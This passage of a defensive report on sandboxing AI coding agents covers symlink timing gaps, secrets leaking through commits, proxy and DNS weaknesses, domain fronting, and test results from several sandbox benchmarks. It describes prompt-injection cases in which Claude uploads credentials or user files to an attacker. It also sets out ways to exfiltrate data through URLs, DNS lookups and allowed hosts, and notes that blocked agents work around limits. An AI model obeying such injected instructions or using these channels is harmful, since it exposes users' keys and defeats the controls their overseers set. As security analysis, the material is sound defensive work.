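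A copy lets Ana review the changes before anything outside the sandbox can run them. She still has to do that review before merging, since a merged `Makefile` is as dangerous as one the agent wrote directly.

### The gap between approving a path and mounting it

When a command needs to write outside the project, the user can approve another folder. The user approves a path, but the sandbox grants access to whatever is at that path when the sandbox starts. If another process replaces the folder with a symbolic link between approval and startup, the sandbox could mount the link's target and give commands write access to a folder the user never approved. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use bug.

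Zed writes that, without a defense, a malicious agent could use this gap to gain write access to any directory it can read. With reads open, that could include Ana's whole home directory.

The gap usually lasts a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt had one chance in 1,000. The probability of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts would be

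1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Zed's developers therefore treat a rare coincidence as something an attacker can bring about. On Linux, Zed opens the approved folder and keeps a handle to it. The handle refers to the folder itself, not to its name, so replacing the folder with a link doesn't change what the handle refers to. If Zed detects a swap, it doesn't run the command.

Zed can't guarantee this for projects on a Windows drive. Its sandbox on Windows runs inside WSL, a Linux environment that reaches the drive through something like a network connection. The handle keeps Linux's view of the folder fixed, but may not do the same for the Windows folder behind it. Zed's developers couldn't exploit this difference in their tests, but they found no documentation ruling out an exploit, so Zed shows a warning.

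If a symbolic link appears at the path of a protected settings file during a session, Claude Code's sandbox also blocks writes to the link's target, but only from the next command on.

### Secrets that leave with a commit

The default rules let a command copy a secret into a project file, and this can happen without an attacker. An agent trying to fix a failed login might paste Ana's database password into a test and leave it there.

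When Ana next commits and pushes her changes, the password goes to the server with them. She runs the push in her own terminal with her own credentials, so the sandbox's domain allowlist doesn't apply. Codex and Zed prevent sandboxed commands from making commits, but that doesn't protect the password if Ana commits the changed file herself. If the repository is public, an attacker can then download the password.

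The write rules can't keep a password out of the files Ana pushes, because almost any file the agent may edit can hold one. A read denial can, as long as it covers every copy of the password. Reviewing the diff will often catch an accidental copy, since a password in a test file is easy to recognize. It is much less likely to catch a deliberate one, which a command could encode as ordinary-looking data or hide in an image. If Ana notices the password only after the push, she has to change it, since git keeps the old version of the file.

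## What must the network rules stop when reads are open?

When reads are open, a sandbox can keep secrets from outsiders only by closing every channel through which data can leave the machine. A command can then read Ana's SSH key but can't send it to anyone. If the sandbox misses even one channel, the key can leak as easily as it would with no sandbox.

Wang and Zheng borrow the developer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make prompt injection dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with open reads has access to private data, and it is exposed to untrusted content whenever it opens a web page or a downloaded package. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on servers, calls network policy the most direct way to remove the third condition.

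In one exercise, a pasted prompt made Claude send out an employee's cloud credentials. Anthropic similarly concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft. A network rule could have blocked the upload, or a file rule could have hidden the credentials. By default, the sandbox has only the network rule.

Anthropic says file limits and network limits each fail without the other, since a command that can change a startup script or hook can get around the network rules later. So when reads are open, secrecy depends on the network rules, which depend on the write rules.

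### The path of one connection

Suppose Ana's agent runs `npm install` in Claude Code's sandbox, and npm needs a package from `registry.npmjs.org`. The command has no direct route to the network. On Linux it runs in a separate network namespace, a private set of network interfaces with no link to the machine's real ones. On a Mac, Seatbelt blocks outgoing connections except the one to a proxy, a program that makes connections for others. *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes another sandbox for coding agents, prints rules of this kind:

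```
(deny network-outbound)
(allow network-outbound (remote ip "localhost:51691"))
```

The last matching clause decides, so a command can connect to port 51691 on the same machine and nowhere else. In Claude Code, as Anthropic documents it, the connection then goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code runs the proxy outside the sandbox and puts its address in environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. npm reads the variable and asks the proxy for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`.
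2. On Linux, the namespace cuts the command off from the proxy too. A relay therefore passes the request through a Unix socket, a special file that lets two programs on one machine exchange data.
3. The proxy compares the hostname with Ana's denied and allowed domains. If neither list covers it, the command waits for a decision.
4. The proxy looks up the host's numerical address. If the name leads only to local addresses, the proxy refuses. Otherwise it connects and passes data in both directions.

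The environment variables only give programs the proxy's address. The namespace or Seatbelt enforces the network rules, so a program that ignores the variables gets no connection. Plain `ssh` and most database drivers fail for this reason, even if Ana has allowed the host. She then has to run them outside the sandbox, where no network rule applies.

The fourth step stops an allowed name from leading to a service on Ana's own machine, or to the address where cloud servers fetch information about themselves. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. An attacker who controls a name can also change its address between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. OpenAI says Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock looks up each allowed name once, when the sandbox starts, and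 keeps that address, so users can't allow hosts with a wildcard.

A command can leak a secret by putting it in a domain name and looking that name up, because the lookup goes to a server that the domain's owner controls. Claude Code's proxy prevents this for domains that aren't on its allowed list by checking the list before it looks up the name. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, which documents the sandboxes this cloud company rents out, warns that if a policy lists only IP addresses, a sandbox that can connect only to a private network may still send data to the whole internet through lookups.

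### Network off, prompts and allowlists

Products differ in what commands can reach by default. Two of the products in the table, Vercel's sandboxes and Docker's (described in Docker's *Local policy*), run the agent in a separate environment.

| Product | Reachable at first | How a command gets a new host |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's machine | Nothing | The user approves a command that needs the network, or turns access on |
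| Codex in the cloud | Everything during setup, nothing once the agent starts | The user turns on access for the environment |
| Claude Code | Nothing | The user answers a prompt, or a second model decides in auto mode |
| Docker | Depends on which of three presets the user picks | The user adds a rule |
| Vercel | The whole internet | No step needed |

The case for open reads is strongest when the network is off, because the agent can't send what it reads over the network. But it also can't install a package or look up documentation online. Codex's cloud version partly solves this by installing dependencies before the agent starts.

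In Codex, the setting that gives commands network access gives them full access unless the user also turns on the feature that routes traffic through a proxy. OpenAI says that enabling the network in the newer permission profiles also gives full access by default, and that most profiles should add domain rules.

In Claude Code's manual mode, Ana sees a prompt the first time a command needs a new host. If she answers "Yes", every later command in that session can reach the host. She is subject to approval fatigue here, as with other prompts, and a hostname gives her little information to base a decision on. In auto mode, the second model approves a host for one command only. The `strictAllowlist` setting blocks unlisted hosts without a prompt.

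Allowlists avoid the interruptions but tend to be long, and a thief needs only one listed host that accepts data. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark that tests coding agents under tight restrictions, uses a fixed list of 205 domains. The preset in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* has about 70, including `github.com`, `gitlab.com` and `google.com`. The middle preset in Docker's *Policies* covers AI providers, package managers, code hosts and container registries.

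### When an empty list left the network open

An empty allowlist should block every network request. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) records that Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the package that Claude Code's sandbox is built on, didn't properly enforce the network sandbox when the policy named no allowed domains. Sandboxed code could then make requests that should have been blocked, until version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

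SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Claude Code's sandbox treated an instruction to block all traffic as permission for all traffic. The sandbox had been generally available since October 20, 2025, and the article dates the fix to November 26. The security researcher Aonan Guan complained that Claude Code's users got no warning, because the official record names a library most of them have never heard of.

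INCIBE lists the bug's severity as 1.8, which is low. That seems too low for a machine with open reads, where the missing rule would have been the main protection against theft of Ana's SSH key. The bug also caused no errors, because commands that should have failed worked. Ana can test for this kind of fault by asking the agent to contact a host she hasn't allowed and refusing any request to retry outside the sandbox. Vercel's firewall blocks all traffic when its policy is empty, and so does Codex's proxy once it is running.

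Guan later found a second flaw. The proxy and the operating system parsed a specially formed hostname differently, so the proxy approved one host while the machine connected to another. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had found the problem itself and shipped a fix on March 31, 2026, three days before Guan's report.

### An allowed host can receive the data

An allowlist can work as intended and still let secrets out. Anthropic describes a case in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, which runs commands in a virtual machine. The allowlist included `api.anthropic.com` because the product can't work without it. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Following those instructions, Claude read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them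 to Anthropic's file storage. The proxy allowed the upload because the host was approved, and the files ended up in the attacker's account.

Allowing a hostname doesn't control which account at that service receives the data. For example, anyone can open an account on `github.com` and store files there. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that lets an attacker do anything a command can do at that host. It fixed this for its own service with a proxy that reads the traffic and passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token.

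Limiting the kinds of request an agent can make only partly protects against leaks. In OpenAI's example, a bug report on GitHub contains an instruction to run a script that sends the latest commit to an outside server. The script uses POST, the usual method for sending data to a website. Codex's cloud version can restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which would block the POST request. But a GET request includes a web address, which can also carry data.

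Limits on volume don't protect a key either. Ana's SSH key is of a type whose secret part has 256 bits. Each hexadecimal character holds 4 bits, so the secret takes

256 / 4 = 64 characters,

which fits easily in one web address. Even if she capped outgoing data at 1,000 characters per session, a command could send 15 such keys. A low cap would do more for a large customer database.

### The proxy may see only a name

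Most web traffic is encrypted with a protocol called TLS. Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the hostname the command supplies and, by default, forwards the encrypted data without decrypting it. Vercel's firewall does much the same for ordinary allowed domains, using the hostname that a program sends unencrypted at the start of a TLS connection.

An encrypted web request names its host twice, once where the firewall can read it and once inside the encrypted part. In a technique called domain fronting, a command could put an allowed name in the readable part and a different site's name in the encrypted part. If one company's servers host both sites, the request may reach the second. Vercel points out that many providers reject requests whose two names differ, and that the traffic still goes only to servers that answer to the allowed name. It recommends allowing narrow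 hostnames whose servers host nothing else.

A newer TLS feature, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the real hostname even at the start of a connection and shows only a public outer name. Modal's *Networking and security*, from another company that rents out sandboxes, explains that its filter allows a connection only if this outer name is on the allowlist. When the filter allows one, it can't tell which site the command is visiting.

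### What it takes to look inside

To check more than the hostname, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic, read the request and encrypt it again. Sandlock can then apply rules to the method and the path, which is the part of a web address after the hostname. For example, Ana could let commands download packages from a registry but not publish any. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a proxy with such rules, used while training an AI model. The proxy checks each request against an ordered list of permissions and denials, and refuses any request that matches none of them. It can also record the requests it would have blocked while letting them through, which makes it easier to write a list that doesn't break ordinary work.

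Such rules can be misleading. In Vercel's firewall, a rule for one path doesn't block the others, so requests that match no rule still go to the allowed host unless the user adds a final rule that rejects them.

Path rules limit leaks but rarely stop them completely, because the choice among permitted requests also carries information. If a rule permits 1,024 different addresses, each request can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so 26 requests are enough to send Ana's key. To read the message, an attacker must see which addresses the command requested, so this works best for someone who runs the host or can see its logs. Commey writes that scanning the content catches only careless or word-for-word leaks, because an attacker can encode the secret first.

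Inspection adds little time. In Wang and Zheng's test, routing each message through Sandlock's supervisor raised the round-trip time from 20 to 55 millionths of a second. The increase is too small to notice in a web request that takes a tenth of a second. However, the test measured only this rerouting and did not include decryption.

Setup and compatibility are the larger problems. Programs accept the re-encrypted traffic only if they trust a certificate authority (an issuer of the certificates that prove a website's identity) that the proxy controls. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes having to add the proxy's authority to the system's list of trusted authorities and to separate lists for individual language runtimes, and having to configure common package managers to use it. Some programs accept only one particular certificate, so they fail even after this setup. Docker's *Network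 policies* describes a bypass for these programs, but the proxy can't detect domain fronting on connections that use it.

Claude Code users who want to inspect the content of network traffic have to supply their own proxy. The built-in proxy has an experimental option to decrypt traffic, but that option is for masking credentials and doesn't filter content. Once traffic goes through a user's own proxy, Claude Code's domain lists, prompts and local-address check no longer apply to it, so nothing else blocks traffic that the proxy allows by mistake.

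### Local services that act for a command

A command can also reach the network through a program outside the sandbox that makes the connection for it, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. The usual example is Docker's background service, which accepts requests through a Unix socket at `/var/run/docker.sock`. Anthropic warns that allowing this socket effectively gives a command access to the whole machine.

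On Linux, open reads make it easier for one agent to use another's network access. *Aegis OS* notes that when a sandbox mounts the whole disk read-only, commands can still see other agents' sockets. Its sandbox therefore requires a random token on every connection to the proxy.

Claude Code can block Unix sockets on Linux, but only with an optional filter that many users may not have installed. Without the filter, a sandboxed command in WSL can start Windows programs that run outside the sandbox, because WSL sends the requests to start them to Windows through a Unix socket.

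On a Mac, the sandbox blocks connections to other local services by default. A user who wants the agent to test a local web server can turn on `allowLocalBinding`, but commands can then reach every service on the machine that listens for local connections. Many of these don't require a password because their developers assumed that only the user could reach them. Anthropic mentions debuggers, which a command can use to act outside the sandbox. Codex's proxy blocks local addresses and Unix sockets until the user lists them as allowed.

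### Lampson's confinement problem

The idea of guarding exits instead of reads is much older than coding agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, studied how a borrowed program could leak a customer's data to the program's owner. He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- **Storage channels** are files and other storage that the program can write and an outsider can read. Ana's project files are one, since she may publish them.
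- **Legitimate channels** are outputs the program has to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for its services, whose amount could encode data. A coding agent's requests to a package registry are similar.
- **Covert channels** are effects that nobody intended for communication. A program can vary how heavily it uses the processor and the disk, and another program can read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

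Total isolation would stop all of them by forbidding the program to call any other program, including the operating system. Lampson considered this impractical. His weaker rule requires every program that a confined program calls to be confined too, unless the customer trusts it not to leak. Docker's service fails this test because it runs outside the sandbox and carries out any request from its caller.

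He proposed that the customer should determine everything the program puts into the legitimate and covert channels. Under that rule, Ana would have to decide in advance which packages the agent requests and when. Codex's cloud version comes fairly close to this when it installs packages first and then takes the agent offline, although a malicious package can still run its own code during setup.

Controlling covert channels this way may require slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. How well this works depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a 10-megabyte customer database, or 80 million bits, would take about 926 days to leak. Ana's SSH key would take 256 seconds. To keep the full key from leaking during an eight-hour session, she would have to hold the channel to less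 than one bit every 112 seconds.

So no set of network rules can guarantee that a key stays secret once a command has read it. Wang and Zheng leave such side channels out of their threat model, which is reasonable for a coding agent. A covert channel needs a receiver that can observe its effect, such as another program on Ana's machine, and an attacker has little reason to set one up while an allowed host accepts plain uploads.

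### The connection to the model

The harness sends command output to the model provider over its own connection, not through the proxy for commands. So if a command prints a file, network rules for commands can't keep the file's contents from the provider, even if they block everything.

Built-in web tools also bypass those rules. Claude Code's `strictAllowlist` setting limits only sandboxed commands, so the agent could read a secret and include it in a web address that it opens with the web-fetching tool. If Ana lets that tool fetch pages from a site without asking her, Claude Code also adds the site to the list of sites that sandboxed commands can reach, so those commands can send data there too.

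Putting the whole harness in a container brings these tools under one set of network rules, but it creates another way for data to leave. The container has to reach the model provider, and Docker warns that a policy allowing only package managers would cut the agent off from its model. Unless something separates the agent's commands from the harness, those commands can also use everything else the provider offers at the same address, as in the Cowork case.

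*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a system for testing coding agents that uses a relay to narrow this exit. The relay adds the provider's credentials itself and, by default, forwards only requests for a model reply. An agent then can't store files with the provider or use web search and code execution that run on the provider's servers, where their traffic would bypass the proxy. But the relay still has to forward the conversation, including any file the agent has read. To keep a file from the provider, Ana has to stop the agent from reading it or use a model on a computer she controls.

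## How well does this arrangement hold in tests?

Much of the evidence on open reads comes from documentation, bug reports and reasoning. Roy, for example, ran only two of his fifteen routes to a protected file. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that researchers test sandboxes and access rules against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. Commey made such a comparison in October 2026, testing several defenses with 74 attacks. One defense closely matches the default rules of today's coding agents. Under it, commands can read any file and write only in the project and a temporary directory, and they have no network access.

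### The 74 attacks

The simulated agent worked on a Mac, in a small Python project whose `.env` file contained a database password and an access key. The test setup also included a home directory with an SSH key and a shell startup file, and a second agent's project, both outside the first project. Every secret was a unique string, so a script could recognize it wherever it appeared. Local servers simulated approved and unapproved hosts and recorded each request.

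Commey judged each attack by its effect and ignored what the defense reported. Commey checked for a secret in a reply or a server's log, a changed file outside the project, an unauthorized commit, or a marker file that the attacker's code could create only by escaping the sandbox. To test delayed execution, the script also ran git or a planted Python interpreter outside any sandbox, as a developer would. Editor tasks and agent hooks need a running editor, so for those the script checked only that the planted file was in place.

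Commey scripted the agent's requests instead of using a language model, and assumed that an attacker already controls the agent. The results therefore measure how well each defense enforces its rules, not how often prompt injection succeeds against a model.

The table shows how many attacks succeeded. The allowlist permits only certain programs, git commands and hosts, and refuses file paths that visibly lead out of the project. The last column shows the results for Commey's own design, and the numbers in parentheses are the attacks it held for a human reviewer.

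| Kind of attack | Attacks | No defense | Allowlist | Allowlist and sandbox | Commey's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5) |
| Program execution | 21 | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2) |
| Delayed execution | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5) |
| Network | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1) |
| Forged or replayed requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Direct action by the agent process | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1) |
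| Total | 74 | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 (14) |

The total of 56 makes the sandbox look worse than it is, because it includes three groups of cases that a sandbox around commands isn't designed to handle: authenticating the agent's requests, tracking what a reviewer approved, and confining the agent process itself. Without those groups, the sandbox failed in 35 of 53 cases.

The sandbox also stopped ten attacks that got past the allowlist. All ten needed a command, or a program that git started, to write outside the project or to make a connection.

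### Which losses came from open reads

Commey lists the goal and outcome of every attack, so the 35 losses can be sorted by what the attacker achieved and by whether a sandboxed command or one of the agent's own tools did the damage:

| What the attacker achieved | Through a sandboxed command | Through the agent's own tools |
|---|---|---|
| Read a secret | 6 | 8 |
| Planted something in the project that runs later | 5 | 5 |
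| Wrote outside the project through a link | 0 | 2 |
| Made a commit without review | 1 | 0 |
| Misused network access | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 23 |

Only the six reads in the first column follow directly from the rule that commands may read anything. Three of them exposed the SSH key in the home directory, so denying reads there would have stopped them. The other three exposed the passwords in the project's `.env` file. A path rule denying `.env` would have stopped two, but the third used a hard link, which such a rule doesn't block.

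In the other eight reads, the agent's built-in file tool opened the secret. In three of these, a sandboxed command had first made the read possible, for instance by creating a link to the file. The tool in this test had no rule about `.env` and checked only whether the path looked like part of the project. Claude Code's permission rules can block such reads, so fewer than 23 attacks should succeed through the built-in tools of a carefully configured product.

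The closest thing to a test of read denials comes from Commey's design. Removing the path rules from the sandbox around its commands let seven more attacks succeed. Three read `.env`, and the other four planted files that would run later. The SSH key stayed safe because this sandbox also blocks access to the home directory.

Commey counts a read as a success once the secret reaches the agent, even if it never leaves the machine, so a sandbox with open reads is bound to fail by that standard. The default relies on network rules to keep the secret from leaving, and these blocked both attempts by a command to open a connection. But the agent's web tool ran outside the sandbox, so a secret the agent had read could still get out. Five of the eight successful attacks through that tool sent a key or token to an approved host, which the attacker may be able to read from.

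### Ten published incidents

The 74 attacks include Commey's reproductions of the mechanisms of ten security incidents that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026. The incidents affected products including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot's command-line version.

The allowlist stopped none of the ten attacks, and adding the sandbox stopped four. In those four, the attacker's code ran inside a sandboxed program and needed to act outside the project. Of the six that succeeded, five planted something in the project that a program outside the sandbox would later run. The sixth used a link in the project to change a file in the home directory. Commey's design blocked seven of the ten attacks and held the other three for review.

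None of the ten incidents involved reading a secret, so they can't be used to assess the risk of open reads. Based on these incidents, delayed execution seems to be the more pressing weakness of the write rules.

However, the simulated sandbox, which failed to stop all eight delayed-execution attacks, had no protected paths. Claude Code and Cursor should stop some of these attacks, because they prevent sandboxed commands from changing editor tasks and some agent hooks. Others would probably still succeed, because the two tools' documented lists of protected paths don't appear to cover virtual environments.

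### What a stricter design gained and cost

In Commey's design, the agent process runs in its own sandbox and can't open project files, start programs or use the network. It sends each request to a broker outside that sandbox. The broker works out which file, program or host the request would actually reach, checks that target against the rules, and carries out the request if they allow it. Any program the broker starts can read only the project, system libraries and the program's own toolchain, so reads are blocked by default.

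Two of the 74 attacks succeeded. Both sent the access key to an approved host in a disguised form. One encoded the key, and the other split it between two requests. The broker scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a key, and this scan caught the undisguised versions.

The 14 attacks held for review shouldn't count as stopped. If the broker runs every request it would normally hold, 18 more attacks succeed, for a total of 20. In a real deployment, between 2 and 20 attacks would succeed, depending on the reviewer. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands, which suggests that a tired reviewer would let some of these attacks through.

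The sandbox around the agent process mattered as much as the broker's rules. Without the sandbox, the agent could bypass the broker, and all ten direct attacks succeeded.

To measure the cost, Commey ran 46 ordinary operations, such as editing files, running tests and making commits, and seven longer workflows:

| | Allowlist and sandbox | Commey's design |
|---|---|---|
| Operations completed | 46 of 46 | 43 of 46 |
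| Approval prompts | 0 | 8 |
| Workflows completed | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

Under Commey's design, a Python script couldn't start another program, create a virtual environment or read the project's `.env`. Only the last failure came from a read restriction. Closed reads caused none of the three workflow failures, which involved a virtual environment, a build that starts other programs and a git shortcut that commits every changed file.

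The ban on starting other programs would cause the most trouble in practice, since nearly every build tool needs to start them. Commey calls the ban blunt but needs it so that no background process can change files while the broker is checking them. Delays were small by comparison, with a typical request taking about 4 milliseconds and Python starting in 26 milliseconds instead of 8.

Closed reads may cause more problems in other projects than they did in this test. The test project was small, and its Python toolchain sat in one known directory, whereas many developers keep tools in their home directories.

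### How far the comparison can be trusted

Commey wrote both the attacks and the broker, the defense that did best against them. While extending the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found and fixed eight flaws in the broker that the existing attacks had missed. The ordinary sandbox got no such repairs, so some of the gap between 56 and 2 reflects the extra work on the broker. Someone else's attacks would probably expose more flaws in it.

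The evaluation is also limited to a single prototype on macOS. Commey hasn't built the Linux version and notes that Landlock can't express the design's deny rules. The sandbox with open reads is a model of what products do, and Commey didn't run any of the affected products.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports a small test in which live agents tried to write a marker file outside the workspace. Codex's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt both stopped the write in the default mode and the mode that accepts edits. In the modes that bypass these checks, nothing restricted the shell. This supports the write rules, but the test didn't involve reading a secret.

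### Open reads with no network

Commey's web tool could still reach approved hosts. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a sandbox where neither commands nor tools could reach any outside host. Their agent was allowed to read a planted secret, and hidden instructions in the project told it to leak the secret or change protected files. In 50 attack runs with the sandbox as the only defense, they observed no harm.

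With this arrangement, the agent completed 18 of 32 harmless runs, and all 14 failures were uploads the user had asked for. Singh and Srinivasa then let a program outside the sandbox send approved requests on the agent's behalf. The uploads worked again, but the secrets also leaked because the program checked only the destination. Next they rejected any upload containing a complete line from the secret file. This allowed all the harmless uploads but missed two attacks that sent only the secret value.

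These results fit the argument that open reads are safest with the network off, but they come from one small model on tasks that Singh and Srinivasa wrote themselves. The model also ran locally, so the test didn't cover what a hosted model's provider would receive.

### What the write and network limits cost

*Permission Denied* measures how much work agents lose under such limits, not how well the limits protect. Twelve combinations of model and harness each attempted 89 command-line tasks, three times per task at each of three levels of restriction.

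The strictest level allows reads everywhere but writes only to the working directories, temporary directories, and certain settings and cache folders. It also limits network access to 205 domains. Seven of the 89 tasks become impossible at this level, six because they require writing to a read-only location and one because it needs a blocked host.

| Restrictions | Average success, all 89 tasks | Success on the 82 tasks that stay possible |
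|---|---|---|
| None, with administrator rights | 74% | 72.5% |
| Ordinary user account | 61% | 66.9% |
| Write and network limits, with privileges reduced further | 59% | 65.1% |

Success rates for individual combinations fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points at the strictest level, compared with no restrictions. But most of the average loss came from removing administrator rights, which a coding agent on a developer's machine usually doesn't have anyway. Adding the write and network limits lowered the average by only about two more points. Four of the twelve combinations did slightly better with those limits, probably by chance, given only three attempts per task.

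The two-point figure doesn't isolate the sandbox's effect, because an ordinary account already can't write to system directories. The benchmark also left folders such as `~/.config` and the harness's own settings folder writable. This avoids some failures but lets commands loosen later restrictions.

The agents ran into the network limits far more often than the write limits. In the 2,051 runs with complete records, the policy blocked 5,250 network requests, 392 attempts to use higher privileges and 158 file operations. Some of the network requests were automatic retries, but the small number of blocked file operations still fits the view that commands need to write to only a few places.

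Blocked agents rarely gave up. They looked for other ways to do the task, such as compiling a tool from source when they couldn't install it. These workarounds raised the average cost per task by 16% to 167%, depending on the combination. *Permission Denied* examined one task in 100 runs per condition and found that the median cost nearly tripled while the success rate stayed at 84%.

### Deciding each access by its context

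A fixed rule treats a read of `.env` the same way for every task. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested a system that takes the task into account. AgentBouncer intercepts programs' requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program, before they take effect. A fixed list approves routine requests. For requests that neither the list nor an earlier decision covers, a second language model judges whether the access is safe and whether the task needs it.

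Joos and Pradel tried 340 attacks, which combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of reaching the agent: injected instructions, a malicious tool, a malicious script on the machine and a project whose tests contained hostile code. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.4% with no defense to 10.6%. The agent solved 73% of its ordinary tasks with AgentBouncer and 71% without it, but the average time per task rose from 60 to 108 seconds. A system of fixed rules about command text let 28.8% of the attacks succeed and refused about a quarter of harmless tool calls.

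Reads were also a weak point for AgentBouncer. In most of the attacks that got through, the step looked harmless on its own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. When the goal was to send a system configuration file to an outside server, the second model allowed the read in three of the four versions but blocked every upload. The result resembles a sandbox that allows all reads but restricts network access, although under AgentBouncer's instructions the model should refuse access to keys and credential files unless the task requires it.

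Wrongly denying a read often did no damage. In the attack runs, 79% of AgentBouncer's mistaken denials were for `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists the machine's user accounts. Commands such as `ls` read it to show the names of file owners, and if they can't read it, they show numbers instead.

Joos and Pradel also tried the fixed list alone, denying everything it didn't cover. No attack succeeded, but task success fell to 8%, mainly because the list didn't let the agent write to the project it was supposed to fix. The drop therefore isn't strong evidence against closing reads. In normal operation, the list's 60 entries covered 96.7% of about 28,000 requests per task, but the remaining 930 or so included the writes the agent needed to save its changes to the project.

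## What does it take to close reads or keep secrets out of reach?

A user who doesn't want to rely on network rules, or on a complete list of secret files, has four options. The sandbox can deny most reads and reopen only the paths the agent needs. The agent can work in a file system that never contained the secrets. A proxy can add credentials to requests after they leave the sandbox. The user can also split a task so that the program that reads private data has no network access.

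| Approach | What it protects | What it tends to break |
|---|---|---|
| Deny broadly and reopen paths | Files outside the reopened paths, even if nobody listed them | Tools that keep their files in the home directory |
| Separate file system | Files that nobody put in it | Setup, local services and software that needs the host's operating system |
| Credentials added by a proxy | The credential, but not the account it opens | Programs that bypass the proxy or reject its certificate |
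| Separate stages | Private data, except what one stage passes to the next | Tasks that must read and send data in a single step |

### Denying the home directory

For Ana, denying broadly takes two lists in her project's Claude Code settings:

```
"denyRead":  ["~", "./.env"],
"allowRead": [".", "~/.pyenv"]
```

These are the read rules from her earlier example, with a dot for the project, plus an entry that again allows reads of the folder where her version manager keeps Python. They hide her SSH key and any credential file that a new tool later puts in her home directory.

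Reopening the project to reads also exposes `.env` and any folder of secrets inside it, according to the website Arrange Act Assert. The same settings therefore have to deny those again with narrower entries, and the one for `.env` is easy to forget. The site also recommends a permission rule for `.env` to stop the built-in Read tool from opening it.

Blocking reads of the home directory can break git as well as language tools. On Linux, `git push` over SSH works inside Claude Code's sandbox once the user allows the host, but Anthropic notes that git may need to read the key from a file, because the sandbox can block the program that normally holds it. If Ana denies reads of `~/.ssh`, her agent can no longer push this way. On a Mac, the denial doesn't affect pushes over SSH, because git over SSH fails in the sandbox anyway.

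Users often deal with such failures by adding exceptions. In the setup makandra describes, the home directory is closed to reads, but git commands may run outside the sandbox so that the agent can rebase and merge. The read rules don't apply to those commands, and git can display files outside any repository. The permission rules then have to block any git command that prints a key, and they can only match the command's text.

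Claude Code's `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting gives much the same result without path rules, apart from a list of exceptions that Anthropic maintains. It also makes some requests to rerun a command outside the sandbox need the user's approval in every mode. Secrets inside the project stay readable, so Ana would still have to deny `.env`. The backup of her SSH key in `/srv` may also stay readable, because `/srv` isn't a home directory or, on her machine, a separate volume.

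### Codex's workspace-only profile

OpenAI publishes an example profile for Codex that goes further and denies the whole disk. The table explains its settings in order.

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `default_permissions = "workspace-only"` | Codex uses this profile unless the user picks another. |
| `extends = ":workspace"` | The profile starts as a copy of the built-in one, with open reads, a writable project and writable temporary directories. `.git` and `.codex` are read-only. |
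| `":root" = "deny"` | Commands lose access to the whole disk, except where a narrower entry grants it. |
| `":minimal" = "read"` | Commands can again read the system paths that common tools need, such as `/usr/bin`. |
| `":tmpdir" = "deny"` | Commands can't use the temporary directory named in the `TMPDIR` variable. |
| `":slash_tmp" = "deny"` | Commands can't use `/tmp`. |

The project stays writable because its entry is narrower than the root's. The profile also hides the key in `/srv/backup`, which none of Ana's earlier rules did.

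Before using it, Ana would need to add `"~/.pyenv" = "read"`, because her version manager's Python is in her home directory. She would also have to deny the `.env` file separately, because it is inside the project. She should probably leave out the last two lines, which OpenAI describes as optional, because compilers write intermediate files to temporary directories. Wang and Zheng had to grant access to those directories in Sandlock for the same reason. But without the two lines, commands can read whatever other programs leave in `/tmp`.

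A profile can also be written from scratch instead of extending `:workspace`. OpenAI advises against this because the author would have to restore the built-in protections by hand. Someone who copied only the read rules could create a profile that hides Ana's photos but lets a command rewrite Codex's settings.

Most of the remaining mistakes in a profile like this cause errors. If Ana forgets to allow `~/.pyenv`, Python doesn't start. The exception is leaving out the `.env` denial, which goes unnoticed because the project is open to reads.

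### An empty home directory

The earlier bubblewrap example put an empty file system over Ana's home directory. *Aegis OS* describes a sandbox that does this on Linux for every home directory on the machine. The sandbox then mounts a few folders read-only, including the Rust compiler, Rust's package cache and the programs in `~/.local/bin`. It leaves out the file next to that cache where Rust's package manager stores login tokens.

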